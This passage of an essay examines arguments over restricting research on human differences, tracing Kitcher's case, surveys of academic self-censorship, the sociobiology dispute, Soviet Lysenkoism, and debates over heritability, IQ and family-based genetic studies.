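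Kitcher suspects that some research on sex, race and behaviour meets these conditions. He concedes that establishing the first two premises would take a lot of detailed sociological work. For the other three premises about society, he relies on history. He writes that, from nineteenth-century skull measurement to modern heritability studies, people widely accepted one claim of natural inequality after another until painstaking work exposed its flaws. Defenders of such research read this history differently, and Kitcher takes their reading as a sign of the bias he describes. This is a weak point because it lets him count disagreement with his premises as evidence for them.

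One could object that the same argument would have silenced Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher answers that they opposed what nearly everyone believed, so the bias ran against them. Researchers who claim to find natural inequalities today may be defying their colleagues, but many other people already suspect that such inequalities exist.

He opposes a ban because he thinks it would do more harm than the research. People would conclude that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and the researchers could pose as heirs of Galileo. He expects much the same if governments merely withdraw funding. He also doesn't expect researchers to hold back voluntarily, since those drawn to the subject will deny his premises. He sees no good way to enforce the moral duty he argues for, and he calls for research into when open debate works and when it breaks down.

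### Distrust, uncorrected errors and policy

Several philosophers have replied that abstaining would leave errors uncorrected. *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi 2012) reports Talisse and Aikin's objection that if conscientious scientists left the field, those who remained would be the most likely to produce biased results. Kitcher answered that nobody else would take up some of the abandoned projects, and that conscientious scientists could still criticize the rest. Eigi, following the philosopher Helen Longino, would not restrict any research. She would accept a field's results as knowledge only if its researchers face criticism from people with varied points of view and respond to it. This deals with bias among scientists, but would protect the group in Kitcher's example only if the public also waited for the criticism.

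Ceci and Williams (2009) defend research on race and intelligence, although they think genes do not explain the differences between groups, a view they say most researchers share. They argue that important progress on the question would never have happened without the incentive to prove opponents wrong. If they are right, a rule that stopped one side from publishing would also have left the other side without some of its best evidence.

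Another reply is that facts do not determine policy. Pinker (2004), in *Why nature & nurture won't go away*, argues that political equality depends on a commitment to treat people as individuals, for example in schools and courts, and not on their being born alike. A society with that commitment could learn of an average difference between groups and still judge each applicant separately. If people reasoned this way, false claims about group differences would do less harm, so C would be smaller and the threshold lower.

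Pinker is right that, logically, no finding about what people are like can settle how to treat them without a value judgement. But Kitcher's first two premises are predictions about what people will do, and people may draw conclusions that do not follow. The biologist H. Allen Orr, reviewing Pinker's *The Blank Slate* for The New York Review of Books in 2003, objected that the liberal values Pinker relies on owe a great deal to Locke and other thinkers who rejected hereditary claims to power, and might never have taken hold if people had always believed what Pinker does about heredity. That may be so, but it does not show that those values would collapse now if people changed their minds about heredity.

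Facts also matter to policy because they help determine which measures will work. Cofnas relies on this when he warns that policies may fail if they are based on a mistaken view of group differences. But if a society can do serious harm by wrongly denying a difference, it can also do so by wrongly believing in one, so Cofnas gives a reason to raise L but none to lower C.

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, warn that the public may reject science that appears to suppress findings for political reasons. Their evidence is indirect, because they cite a study in which the journal *Nature* lost some people's trust by endorsing Joe Biden for president, which is different from declining to publish a paper. They also suggest that if qualified scientists avoid a subject, extremists may monopolize it.

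### How often scientists discourage research

Clark, Jussim and colleagues gathered existing evidence on how often scientists try to keep research from an audience for reasons other than its quality. In one national survey of staff at American four-year colleges and universities, 34 per cent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and between 4 and 11 per cent had faced discipline, or threats of it, over their teaching or research. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group that employed some of the article's authors, recorded 486 cases between 2000 and June 2023 in which people targeted scholars for their teaching or scholarship. In 64 of these, scholars targeted a colleague's scholarship, nearly always over concerns about harm. That is a small number for more than twenty years, but a list of known incidents will miss most private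 warnings from a supervisor or editor.

Some journals have made harm an explicit criterion. *Nature Human Behaviour* announced that it might reject or retract articles that could undermine the dignity of human groups. Clark, Jussim and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to weigh harms before publishing work that increases the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic, but they complain that in the behavioural sciences hardly anyone has checked whether the harms editors fear occur. Without such checks, an editor who applies the threshold rule has to guess at C.

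For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo, then chose ten of those conclusions for a survey. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors to take it, and 470 did. For each conclusion, the professors rated how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it, from 0 (no discouragement) to 100. The average rating ranged from about 6, for the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, to about 23, for the claim that genes explain at least a tenth of race differences in intelligence test scores. The professors disagreed most about this last claim, and a minority wanted to strongly discourage research on it.

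The professors also rated possible reasons for retracting a paper, on a scale from never to always legitimate. Data fraud averaged 99, and moral concern that the conclusions could harm vulnerable groups averaged 30. Moral concern averaged 38 among women and 24 among men, and more left-leaning professors rated it somewhat higher than others did. These differences are modest, and the profession is mostly left-leaning, but they fit the suggestion that people's politics affect how they weigh possible harms. Only about one in ten of those invited took part. The sample resembled the wider population of psychology professors in age, sex, rank and politics, but professors with the most reason to hide their views may have declined.

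The professors did not show the bias that Kitcher fears. On average, they rated the claim about genes and race differences at 29 on a 100-point scale from certainly false to certainly true. But Kitcher's premises concern the whole society, and he expects the bias to be stronger outside universities. The average may also be a poor guide to what psychologists say in public, because for nine of the ten conclusions, professors who thought the conclusion true were more reluctant to share their views.

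This kind of silence can distort p, the other number in the threshold rule. Suppose researchers do twenty equally good studies of a claim, ten for it and ten against, but publish all ten against it and only five for it. A reader who counts the published studies will think the claim less probable than the full twenty would suggest. Another reader, who has heard that scientists suppress favourable findings but doesn't know how many, may imagine fifty missing studies instead of five and overestimate p.

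## The dispute over sociobiology

The critics of sociobiology whom Kitcher describes said they were concerned with the evidence. Wilson believed they had attacked his book because it threatened their political views. The two sides set out their cases in print between November 1975 and March 1976, so readers can check each side's accusations against what the other wrote.

Wilson's *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* is mostly about animals. By his own description, only the last of its 27 chapters and scattered paragraphs elsewhere deal with people. Much of the excitement among biologists was about an old puzzle: how natural selection could produce animals that help others to their own detriment. The biologist William Hamilton had pointed out that relatives carry copies of the same genes. A gene that makes an animal help a relative can therefore spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied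 by their degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Biologists call this kin selection. Relatedness is one half between parent and child and one quarter between aunt and niece, so a gene that makes an animal give up one offspring can spread only if the animal's siblings raise more than two extra ones as a result. *Politics by Scientific Means and Science by Political Means*, by the sociologist Segerstråle (2000), gives the example of a bird whose alarm call endangers it but saves many of its relatives.

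In the last chapter, Wilson proposed studying people as zoologists from another planet would. He suggested that aggression, the different roles of men and women, moral feeling and even religious belief might have a genetic basis, and he expected the social sciences to become branches of biology. He later said that he had meant the chapter as a beginning and thought human social behaviour was closer to the environmental extreme than the genetic one. Still, the chapter made large claims for so few pages, and The New York Times announced them on its front page.

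### The letter of November 1975

Allen and colleagues wrote only one sentence about sterilization laws and gas chambers, and it refers to earlier theories. They had just listed Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", the eugenicist Charles Davenport, and Arthur Jensen, who had recently suggested a genetic basis for racial differences in intelligence. They had also quoted John D. Rockefeller, who called the growth of a large business a survival of the fittest. The next paragraph introduces sociobiology as the latest attempt to revive the same theories. Putting Wilson's book at the end of this list connected him with people who had wanted sterilization, but the signers never claimed that he wanted it himself. Their history, even if accurate, bears on whether Wilson's claims are true only if he repeated the earlier errors.

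The five numbered objections, which take up about half the letter, were meant to show that he had. The signers complained that Wilson lacked evidence for particular genes and for the multiplier effect, and that he went from saying that culture might depend on genes to assuming that it did. They objected that he described ant colonies in human terms, such as "slavery" and "caste", which made the human versions look like products of the same causes. They also objected that he relied on guesses about prehistoric life, in which men hunted big game while women stayed at home. Finally, they wrote that he could explain anything by adaptation because he treated the exceptions, such as social unrest, as leftovers from an earlier way of life.

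Political remarks run through these objections. The signers added to their point about ants that Wilson made human slavery seem natural, and to their point about adaptation that he justified the present social order. The argument is no weaker without these remarks, since two things with the same name need not have the same cause. The signers ended by explaining that they took the book seriously because it seemed to signal a new wave of such theories, not because they saw scientific merit in it. Their reason for writing was therefore political, although much of what they wrote was about evidence. The magazine Quillette (2025), defending Wilson, wrongly claimed that they avoided any discussion of methods or mechanisms. They discussed the multiplier effect, which is a mechanism, and drawing conclusions about people from ants, which is a method.

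In *For Sociobiology*, Wilson (1975) called the link to the gas chambers an "ugly, irresponsible, and totally false accusation". He also corrected two points of fact. First, he had written that summer that ant slavery was too remote from human slavery to offer any moral or political lesson. Second, the signers had misquoted him on the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who thought that culture had largely taken over from genes. They presented the words "the very opposite could be true" as Wilson's reply to Dobzhansky, but in the book those words come fourteen lines later and make a narrower point, that a trait may have a genetic basis even if a few societies lack it.

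The second correction removes most of the support for the charge that Wilson shifted from saying "might" to saying "is". But he did not answer the objections about particular genes and the multiplier effect. He spent the rest of his reply on his own political views and the signers' conduct. Two signers worked in his building, yet he learned of the letter only three days before it appeared.

### The exchange in *BioScience*

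In March 1976 the journal *BioScience* printed a longer critique, *Sociobiology: Another Biological Determinism* (Sociobiology Study Group, 1976), together with Wilson's response. The critics now numbered 35 and belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing organization of scientists. The paper again begins with politics, citing Spencer's view that starvation cleansed society of the unfit and a 1940 article in which the zoologist Konrad Lorenz called for the extermination of part of the population. The rest of the paper is mostly about evidence.

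The group said there was no direct evidence for genes behind human social arrangements. Researchers cannot breed people or control their upbringing, so they had hardly begun to study the genetics of normal behaviour. The group complained that Wilson would introduce a gene for the sake of argument and soon write as if it existed. Wilson (1976), in *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology*, replied that he had never imagined a single gene for spite, like the gene for flower colour in peas. He thought that many genes contributed, and he based this on a comparison between species, since nobody could raise a child to live like a ring-tailed lemur or a lemur to live like a child.

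Genes obviously help to explain why people do not live like lemurs, but this establishes much less than Wilson had suggested in his last chapter. Genes might still have little to do with why people conform, fight wars or divide work between the sexes, because a species with a flexible brain could learn to do all of these. The Study Group had already granted that the capacity for social behaviour is part of human biology, and called this insight trivial.

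Both sides quoted selectively on differences between cultures. The group accused Wilson of stating as fact that genetic differences lie behind cultural ones. Wilson replied by quoting his own sentence, which said only that such differences "might predispose" societies to differ, and agreed that there was no firm evidence. But he did not mention a phrase the group had quoted from the same discussion, in which he wrote that genes "maintain a certain amount of influence" on the qualities behind cultural variation.

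The argument about animals depends on the distinction between homology and analogy. Two species share a homologous trait if they inherited it from a common ancestor, as people and bats inherited the bones of the arm. A trait is analogous if it evolved separately to do the same job, like the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. Only homology suggests that the same genes are involved, and the Study Group argued that most of Wilson's comparisons were not even good analogies. Slave-making ants capture the young of another species, which then work without compulsion, so "domestication" would describe the practice as well as "slavery" does. Wilson asked whether zoologists should also give up words like "communication" and "parental care". Facial expressions gave him a stronger answer, because they are so alike in people and some monkeys that they may be homologous, but that would be little evidence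 that social institutions are too.

The group also used population genetics against Wilson. Islam rose to political dominance and declined in fewer than 30 generations, too quickly for natural selection to have played much part. If 10 per cent of people carry a gene variant that gives them 1 per cent more surviving children than others, about 13 per cent will carry it after 30 generations. Wilson agreed, and said that no sociobiologist he knew had ever explained such episodes genetically. But the group's complaint was that the multiplier effect would let him explain them with tiny genetic differences, and he did not defend the multiplier effect in this reply either.

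He put more effort into the politics, accusing the group of a "Fallacy of the Political Consequent", the assumption that each biological theory leads to one political programme. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought people learned nearly all their behaviour, and the radical left detested his politics. The linguist Noam Chomsky, himself on the left, believed in an inborn human nature and warned that rulers could mould people who had none. These examples show that belief in human nature isn't necessarily conservative, but the group could still be right that conservatives find it more useful.

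Wilson, like his critics, was careless in describing the other side's views. He wrote that they believed all social behaviour is learned, although they had said in the 1975 letter that they were not denying genetic components. After insisting that his book had no political message, he ended by drawing a political conclusion from biology, recommending "a sense of reserve" about plans for radical social change based on utopian intuition.

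### Adaptive stories and spandrels

The Study Group's broadest scientific charge was that sociobiologists could explain any behaviour. They could say that selfishness helps the individual, that helping relatives is kin selection, and that helping strangers is reciprocal altruism, in which the favour is returned later. Wilson had suggested that homosexuality might persist because gay members of early societies helped bring up their relatives' children. The group called such explanations "just-so" stories and concluded that the theory could not be tested.

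The group had good grounds for saying that Wilson had not tested his stories, but went too far in saying that nobody could. For kin selection to favor the trait, a man who has one child fewer must enable his siblings to raise more than two extra children, and a researcher can count nieces and nephews. The count would come from living societies and not the ancient ones where the trait supposedly evolved, so it would not be decisive, but it could certainly count against the theory. The group also cited societies whose leaders have no more mates than other men as evidence against one of Wilson's claims, which would make no sense if the claim were untestable.

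Three years later, two members of the group made the argument more carefully. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, began with the cathedral of St Mark in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. The arches unavoidably leave tapering triangular spaces between them, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. Artists filled each space with a mosaic of an evangelist, and the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect had designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin thought that adaptationists, who explain traits as products of natural selection, often made the same mistake. They compared adaptationists to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles.

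One of Gould and Lewontin's human examples involved Wilson. The anthropologist Michael Harner had proposed that the Aztecs sacrificed people because they were short of meat, and Wilson used the idea in a later book to illustrate an inherited taste for meat. Gould and Lewontin replied that only people of high rank ate the victims, and that they ate only the limbs. They thought it more likely that the Aztecs sacrificed people for other reasons, and that some Aztecs then ate the bodies.

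Their best example is an experiment by the sociobiologist David Barash, who put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female had laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning male attacked the dummy and, less often, his mate. Later, he attacked the dummy less and his mate hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs appear, when he might end up raising another male's young. But the male might also have recognized the dummy from the first time. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to another male for the first time after the eggs appeared.

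Other researchers then repeated the experiment on a related species and found that males never attacked their mates. They suggested that females might be harder to replace in that species, and presented both results as consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if it cannot fail. They did not doubt natural selection, which they regarded as the most important cause of evolution, but they wanted biologists to consider five alternatives to the usual adaptive explanation:

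| Alternative | Example |
|---|---|
| Chance | A new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established |
| A side effect of selection on something else | *Tyrannosaurus* may have had tiny front legs because its head and hind legs grew larger |
| Selection without better adaptation, or adaptation without selection | A mutation that doubles the number of eggs can spread even if no more young survive; corals take shapes that suit the current because the current shapes them as they grow |
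| Several equally good solutions | Land snails on different islands develop thick white shells in different ways |
| A new use for an existing part | If blushing helps to attract mates, that still does not explain why blood is red |

Adaptationists answered that Gould and Lewontin had caricatured them. Segerstråle reports that Richard Dawkins called the assumption of adaptation a research tool, not a belief, and said that modern adaptationists would reject many of Dr Pangloss's explanations. John Maynard Smith wrote that the aim was to test particular hypotheses, not to show that nature always finds the best design. In *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, Queller (1995) conceded that sociobiologists in the 1970s had rushed to publish hypotheses, sometimes with little regard for evidence. He compared them to prospectors who stake their claims first and test the nuggets later,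 but he thought that much of what they proposed had proved correct by 1995.

These answers work well for individual hypotheses. Gould and Lewontin's own suggestion for the bluebirds shows that Barash's idea was testable, though he had not tested it properly. The answers are weaker against the complaint about what researchers do after a test fails. If researchers always replace one adaptive story with another, no result will count against the assumption that some adaptive story is right. Dawkins can say that a research tool only needs to be useful, but its usefulness does not show that most traits are adaptations. The best remedy is to test adaptive and non-adaptive explanations against each other. Queller reports that many biologists who cite the spandrels paper now discuss its alternatives before rejecting them, which is at least part of what Gould and Lewontin asked for. Adaptationists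 are still answering the charge, and *Evolutionary Psychology is Falsifiable* (2026) is a recent attempt.

Queller's title also mocks his opponents' Marxism, but their politics don't affect the argument about bluebirds, and no social policy depends on it. The objection to untested stories would be just as good if two conservatives had written it. If researchers had tested all the claims in Wilson's last chapter and found them true, the critics could still have worried about how governments would use the results but would have had no reason left to call the claims false.

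### Whether theories do harm whatever their authors intend

The Study Group's concern was legitimation, by which they meant making an arrangement such as men's power over women look natural and so beyond criticism. They insisted that Wilson's motives were not the issue, because a theory can have this effect whether or not its author intends it. His protests that he was no reactionary therefore did not answer their objection.

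Science for the People's *Sociobiology: Tool for Social Oppression* (1976) criticized an article in which Wilson guessed that a division of labor between men and women would persist even in the freest and most equal future society. Wilson had added that his guess could never justify anything less than sex-blind admissions and free personal choice. The group compared him to someone who builds a hydrogen bomb and then says he never meant anyone to use it.

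The comparison is unfair in one respect. A bomb destroys whatever it hits, but a theory about sex roles keeps women out of jobs only if people draw a conclusion from it, and Wilson had told them not to. The group would reply that people will draw it anyway. Their own article gives this reply some support, because they wrote that if behaviour is genetically determined, efforts to solve the resulting social problems must fail. That does not follow, since short-sightedness is partly inherited and glasses correct it. But if opponents of sociobiology could make this mistake, its admirers could make it too.

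Whether many people did is a factual question, and the group's evidence on it was weak. Rockefeller liked the phrase, but his remark doesn't show that he would have run his business differently without it. The critics also pointed to a school film, a biology curriculum and a cover story in *Time*, which show that the ideas were spreading but not that they changed any policy. By 1980 the accusations had become more specific. The Harvard Crimson's *Protestor Labels Theories 'Racist' Before Science B-15* (1980) reports that a speaker from the International Committee Against Racism, invited to address Wilson's class, accused him of helping the Ku Klux Klan and Britain's National Front. Even if proved, the accusation would have been only a misuse objection.

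In a 1975 interview that Segerstråle quotes, Lewontin said that scientists knew so little about the genetics of human behaviour, and powerful people so needed excuses, that any research on it was bound to produce a pseudo-science that people would misuse. Kitcher later made a similar argument against some research on human differences. Lewontin's argument weakens as methods improve, because there is less reason to expect pseudo-science.

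### The 1978 attack on Wilson

In February 1978 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) held a two-day symposium on sociobiology in Washington. Beckwith and Lange (1978), in *AAAS*, reported for Science for the People that about six of the twenty or so speakers were directly critical, and that Gould received the largest ovation for a talk that criticized one of Barash's studies in detail. As Wilson was about to speak, 10 to 15 members of the Committee Against Racism marched onto the stage, accused him of racism and genocide, and poured water over his head. Wilson, who had a broken ankle in a cast, dried himself and read his talk.

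The protest helped Wilson. Much of the audience gave him a standing ovation. One of the two reporters stood up after the talk to dissociate Science for the People from the attack, but both reporters found it hard to challenge what Wilson had said. They complained that the press paid too much attention to the water and too little to the criticism. In an interview with Dreger (2021), *A Conversation with E.O. Wilson (1929–2021)*, Wilson recalled that Gould had told the demonstrators he understood their motives but that violence was the wrong way to achieve their goals. According to the magazine Skeptic, Gould borrowed Lenin's phrase about infantile leftism.

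Wilson still held Gould and Lewontin partly responsible for stirring up the opposition. He had some reason to, because students at Harvard had cited the Study Group's statement when they handed out leaflets calling his book "dangerously racist". A professor in the group had told the student newspaper that sociobiology was not a racist doctrine, but that any genetic determinism could feed racist beliefs, a distinction the students dropped. Wilson told Dreger that racism had never entered his thinking, but some historians have disputed this since reading letters he left at his death in 2021.

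### Two ideas of good science

Segerstråle, who interviewed many of the participants, thinks the politics concealed a disagreement about how to do science. Wilson and his allies built models with hypothetical genes, worked out what would follow, and expected geneticists to fill in the details later, which was normal practice in their fields. Many of the critics had trained in laboratories, where scientists were not supposed to talk about a gene until someone had identified it. By that standard, Wilson's last chapter was bad science almost by definition, though by the standard of his own field it was an early stage of good science.

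The two sides also differed over a scientist's duty. Segerstråle calls most scientists "planters", who produce new knowledge, expect colleagues to correct errors eventually, and leave society to decide how to use the results. "Weeders" such as Lewontin thought they had a duty to expose bad science that could do social harm, even in fields far from their own. Each side looked for a political motive in the other. Planters had followed the normal rules of their field and were astonished when colleagues accused them in public, while weeders could see no good scientific reason for the planters' claims.

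This explains much of the mutual suspicion without assuming that anyone was dishonest. It also explains why more argument about "the evidence" did so little good. When the Study Group said there was no evidence for genes for social behaviour, they meant that nobody had found such genes. When Wilson called the evidence for genetic influence decisive, he meant comparisons between species. Both statements could be true. *Veritable origins or specious?*, a review in Times Higher Education, concluded that the camps could never have a strictly scientific dispute because they agreed on so little about what good science was. That is too pessimistic, since both camps could have accepted the missing bluebird test.

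Segerstråle also considers whether Gould and Lewontin used the political quarrel to get their scientific criticism of adaptationism heard. Gould told a Science for the People meeting in 1984 that they had taken a strong position in order to open up the debate. But he was looking back nine years later, and Segerstråle finds it hard to believe that anyone planned the controversy this way from the start. She thinks that scientific and moral aims were mixed on both sides. Wilson, for example, hoped to base ethics on biology and so provide an alternative to religion. *The Cultural Politics of the Sociobiology Debate* offers a different history, in which much of the quarrel reflected a growing struggle over multiculturalism in the humanities.

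### Surveys of adaptationists' politics

*Testing the Controversy* (Tybur, Miller and Gangestad, 2007) used an online survey of 168 psychology PhD students in the United States to test whether conservative politics draws people to evolutionary explanations. If it did, adaptationists should be more conservative than their colleagues. The 31 students who called themselves adaptationists were much less conservative than typical Americans, and no more conservative than the other students. They also favoured rigorous quantitative methods more strongly than the others did, which does not fit their portrayal as pseudo-scientists.

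Lyle and Smith (2012), in *How Conservative Are Evolutionary Anthropologists?*, did much the same with anthropology students just before the 2008 presidential election. Of the 271 students in the final sample, 86 gave "evolutionary" as their main theoretical approach. About 65 per cent of these 86 identified with the Democratic Party and 2 per cent with the Republicans, compared with 36 and 28 per cent of the public. Barack Obama had the support of 88 per cent of them. They differed clearly from the other anthropology students on only three of fifteen questions: they were slightly more liberal on the separation of church and state, and slightly less liberal on raising the minimum wage and on privatising social security.

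The samples are small. Tybur and colleagues compared a group of 31 students with a group of 137, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations on the difference between the groups' averages. They could easily have missed a modest difference, but not a large one. Only about a quarter of the students Lyle and Smith invited took part, and conservatives in a very liberal field may have been less willing to answer. Both surveys also came more than thirty years after Wilson's book, and students who chose an evolutionary approach in the 2000s may have had different politics from the people who founded the field.

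Even a perfect survey of researchers' political views would answer only part of the charge. It would be relevant to the Study Group's remark that "deeply conservative politics" leads people to see adaptation everywhere, and to later accusations, such as one quoted by Lyle and Smith that the field is right-wing "through and through". But it would leave the charge of legitimation unanswered, because liberal authors can write theories that conservatives find useful. Lyle and Smith acknowledge that they measured researchers' views, not how their research was used. They knew of a few evolutionary anthropologists who had drawn conservative conclusions about policy and others who had drawn progressive ones, but they did not count either group.

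## Disputes over heredity, poverty and human violence

Wilson kept his post at Harvard throughout the dispute over sociobiology, but Soviet geneticists who faced a similar accusation were dismissed, and some lost their lives. In October 1947 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko wrote to Stalin that genetics in capitalist countries served eugenics and racism and had nothing to do with farming, and Stalin replied four days later that he agreed.

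### Genetics under Stalin

Geneticists who followed Gregor Mendel held that parents pass on genes, and that a plant's surroundings do not change the genes in its seeds. Lysenko's school denied that genes exist. It taught that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so a breeder could "retrain" wheat by changing its surroundings.

Lysenko made his name with vernalization, chilling winter wheat seeds so that farmers could sow them in spring. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that Soviet experts called the technique promising in 1929 and asked for thorough tests. In 1931 the government ordered farms to adopt it without waiting for the tests. By 1935 it had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the chilled seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure. He kept official support partly because he promised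 new varieties in two or three years, while geneticists asked for four or five. The government badly wanted quick results because about six million people had died in the famine of 1932 and 1933.

Lysenko also argued from ideology. *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko 1950), his 1948 address to the Soviet agricultural academy, divided biology into a materialist camp and a reactionary one. He rejected the idea of competition within a species partly because Darwin had taken it from the economist Thomas Malthus, whom he considered a reactionary. This comes very close to a pure genetic fallacy, judging an idea by its origin. The link between genetics and eugenics, however, was real. Nikolai Kol'tsov, a leading Soviet geneticist, had headed the Russian Eugenics Society in the 1920s, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller, who worked in Moscow in the 1930s, urged Stalin to adopt a eugenic programme. But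 Muller had also shown that X-rays cause mutations, and anyone with fruit flies and an X-ray machine could check that without sharing his politics.

The state settled the argument by force. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. Nikolai Vavilov had collected seeds from about 50 countries in the hope of ending hunger. The police arrested him in 1940, after Lysenko and his chief ideologist complained about him to the prime minister, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Even so, biologists went on teaching genetics and criticizing Lysenko until 1948. That April the head of the party's science section also criticized Lysenko, but soon had to write a letter of repentance, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology*.

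At the academy's session that August, 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. One pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with varieties that geneticists had bred. Lysenko then announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight immediately recanted. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or their rank. Lysenko had promised Stalin a wheat yield of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual yield, but never came close to achieving it.

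In 1955, more than 300 scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko's dominance. Physics institutes began to shelter genetics laboratories, but Lysenko kept the support of Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, until the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Genetics then returned to schools and universities, although the evidence for it had been good enough decades earlier.

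Biologists now accept that Lysenko was wrong about genes, although Borinskaya and colleagues describe recent attempts in Russia to restore his reputation. One book, published in 2014 with money from a culture ministry programme, calls geneticists national traitors. Another, by a biostatistician, presents him as a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of chemical marks that change how active a gene is. Plants sometimes pass such marks to their offspring, but the marks act on genes, which Lysenko's school said did not exist.

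### Jensen and *The Bell Curve*

In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued in the *Harvard Educational Review* that extra schooling for poor children had failed to raise their IQs much. He put the heritability of IQ at about 80 per cent, and thought it reasonable to suppose that genes contributed to the gap between the average scores of Black and white Americans, then about 15 points. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray argued that IQ predicts income and many other outcomes better than parents' social position does. They thought genes and environment probably both contributed to racial gaps in IQ, but declined to say how much each did.

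Critics could point to documented political links. Jensen later took grants from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation set up in 1937. One of its first projects was to distribute a Nazi film about eugenics to American churches and schools. In 1984, Murray had proposed abolishing most federal welfare, and *The Bell Curve* recommended ending payments that it argued encouraged poor women to have children.

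Some of Jensen's evidence was also faulty. He had relied partly on the British psychologist Cyril Burt, who reported on identical twins raised in different homes. In the early 1970s Leon Kamin, a left-wing psychologist, noticed that Burt had given the same correlation, 0.771, for 21 pairs of twins, then for more than 30, and then for 53. In real data, a correlation almost never stays the same to three decimal places as the sample grows. Psychologists stopped using Burt's figures, and Jensen himself published a list of their inconsistencies. But later studies of separated twins, by researchers with no connection to Burt, also found high correlations, so the claim that genes affect IQ still had support without Burt's data.

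### Heritability within and between groups

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Suppose test scores in a town have a variance of 225, and genetic differences account for 90 of it. Heritability is then 90/225, or 40 per cent. This does not mean that 40 per cent of any child's score comes from genes. If the town gives all its children equally good schools, and the variance due to environment falls from 135 to 60, heritability rises to 90/150, or 60 per cent, although nobody's genes have changed.

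Heritability within two groups also does not explain a difference between them. A gardener plants the same mixture of seeds in two trays. In good soil the plants grow to 90, 100 and 110 centimetres, and in poor soil to 60, 70 and 80. Within each tray all the plants get the same soil, so heritability is 100 per cent. The 30-centimetre difference between the trays' averages is entirely due to the soil.

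Jensen knew this, as did Herrnstein and Murray, who used a subtler argument. If heritability is 60 per cent, environment accounts for the other 40 per cent of the variance in IQ, or 90 out of 225. The corresponding standard deviation is about 9.5 points. For environment alone to produce a 15-point gap, the average environment of Black Americans would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations worse than that of white Americans, at roughly the sixth percentile of the white distribution. Herrnstein and Murray found a difference that large implausible.

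The same reasoning would rule out a rise in test scores that did happen. The political scientist James Flynn found that young Dutch men tested in 1982 scored about 20 points higher than those tested in 1952. By the same calculation, their average environment must have improved by 2.1 standard deviations, since thirty years is far too short for genetic change to explain the rise. Whatever raised the Dutch scores probably varied little among men of the same age, so studies of individual differences could not detect it. Such studies could also miss the effects of racial discrimination, because it affects whole groups differently.

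### What family studies have changed

Researchers can now examine DNA directly, which they could not do when Jensen wrote. In a genome-wide association study, they test many genetic variants, one at a time, to see which are more common in people with, say, more years of schooling. A variant can be more common in these people because it affects learning, but also because their ancestors came from a richer region, because educated people tend to marry each other, or because parents who carry it bring up their children differently. Geneticists call this last case an indirect genetic effect.

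Comparing siblings removes most of this confusion, since chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child receives. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, published in 2022, combined data on 178,086 siblings and compared genetic effects estimated between siblings with those estimated in the wider population for 25 traits. The sibling estimates were smaller for education, cognitive ability, height and several other traits. For most molecular traits, such as cholesterol, the two estimates were nearly the same. One would expect this pattern if family and social background had inflated the earlier estimates for education.

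A Norwegian study of parents and children found a seemingly larger change. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* reports 26 variants associated with school achievement, only one of which still passed the usual statistical test once the researchers took the parents' genes into account. The margins of error for achievement also grew by 37 per cent, so a variant that had only just passed the test would now fail it even if its estimated effect had not changed. In the same study, the number of variants for height fell from 98 to 5, and researchers do not take this to mean that genes have little influence on height.

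The size of the effects is a better guide than the number of variants. *Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* cites an earlier meta-analysis that put parents' indirect genetic effects on education at about half the size of direct effects. On that figure, about a third of the association in an ordinary study would come from parents' genes acting through the home. A weakness of the sibling method is that it usually assumes one sibling's genes do not affect the other sibling. *Indirect genetic effects of siblings* (Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2026) extends two family methods so that researchers can estimate such effects.

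These results count against both extremes. Genes do affect how people do at school, and *Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment* gives the heritability of educational attainment as 41 to 47 per cent. But some of what earlier DNA studies attributed to a person's own genes was the effect of family background. So if someone added up the variants into a score and compared the averages of two racial groups, the score would reflect differences in wealth and upbringing in the population in which researchers built it. Such scores also predict less well for people of other ancestries.

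The family studies cannot settle what causes racial gaps, since siblings normally belong to the same group, but other studies offer more direct evidence. In 1961 the German psychologist Klaus Eyferth reported on the IQs of children born to German women and American soldiers after the war. Those with white fathers averaged about 97, and those with Black fathers about 96.5. This result is weakened because the army had screened recruits by test scores, so the fathers may not have been typical. In 2006 Flynn and the economist William Dickens estimated that Black Americans had gained 4 to 7 IQ points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002, though Jensen disputed their choice of tests.

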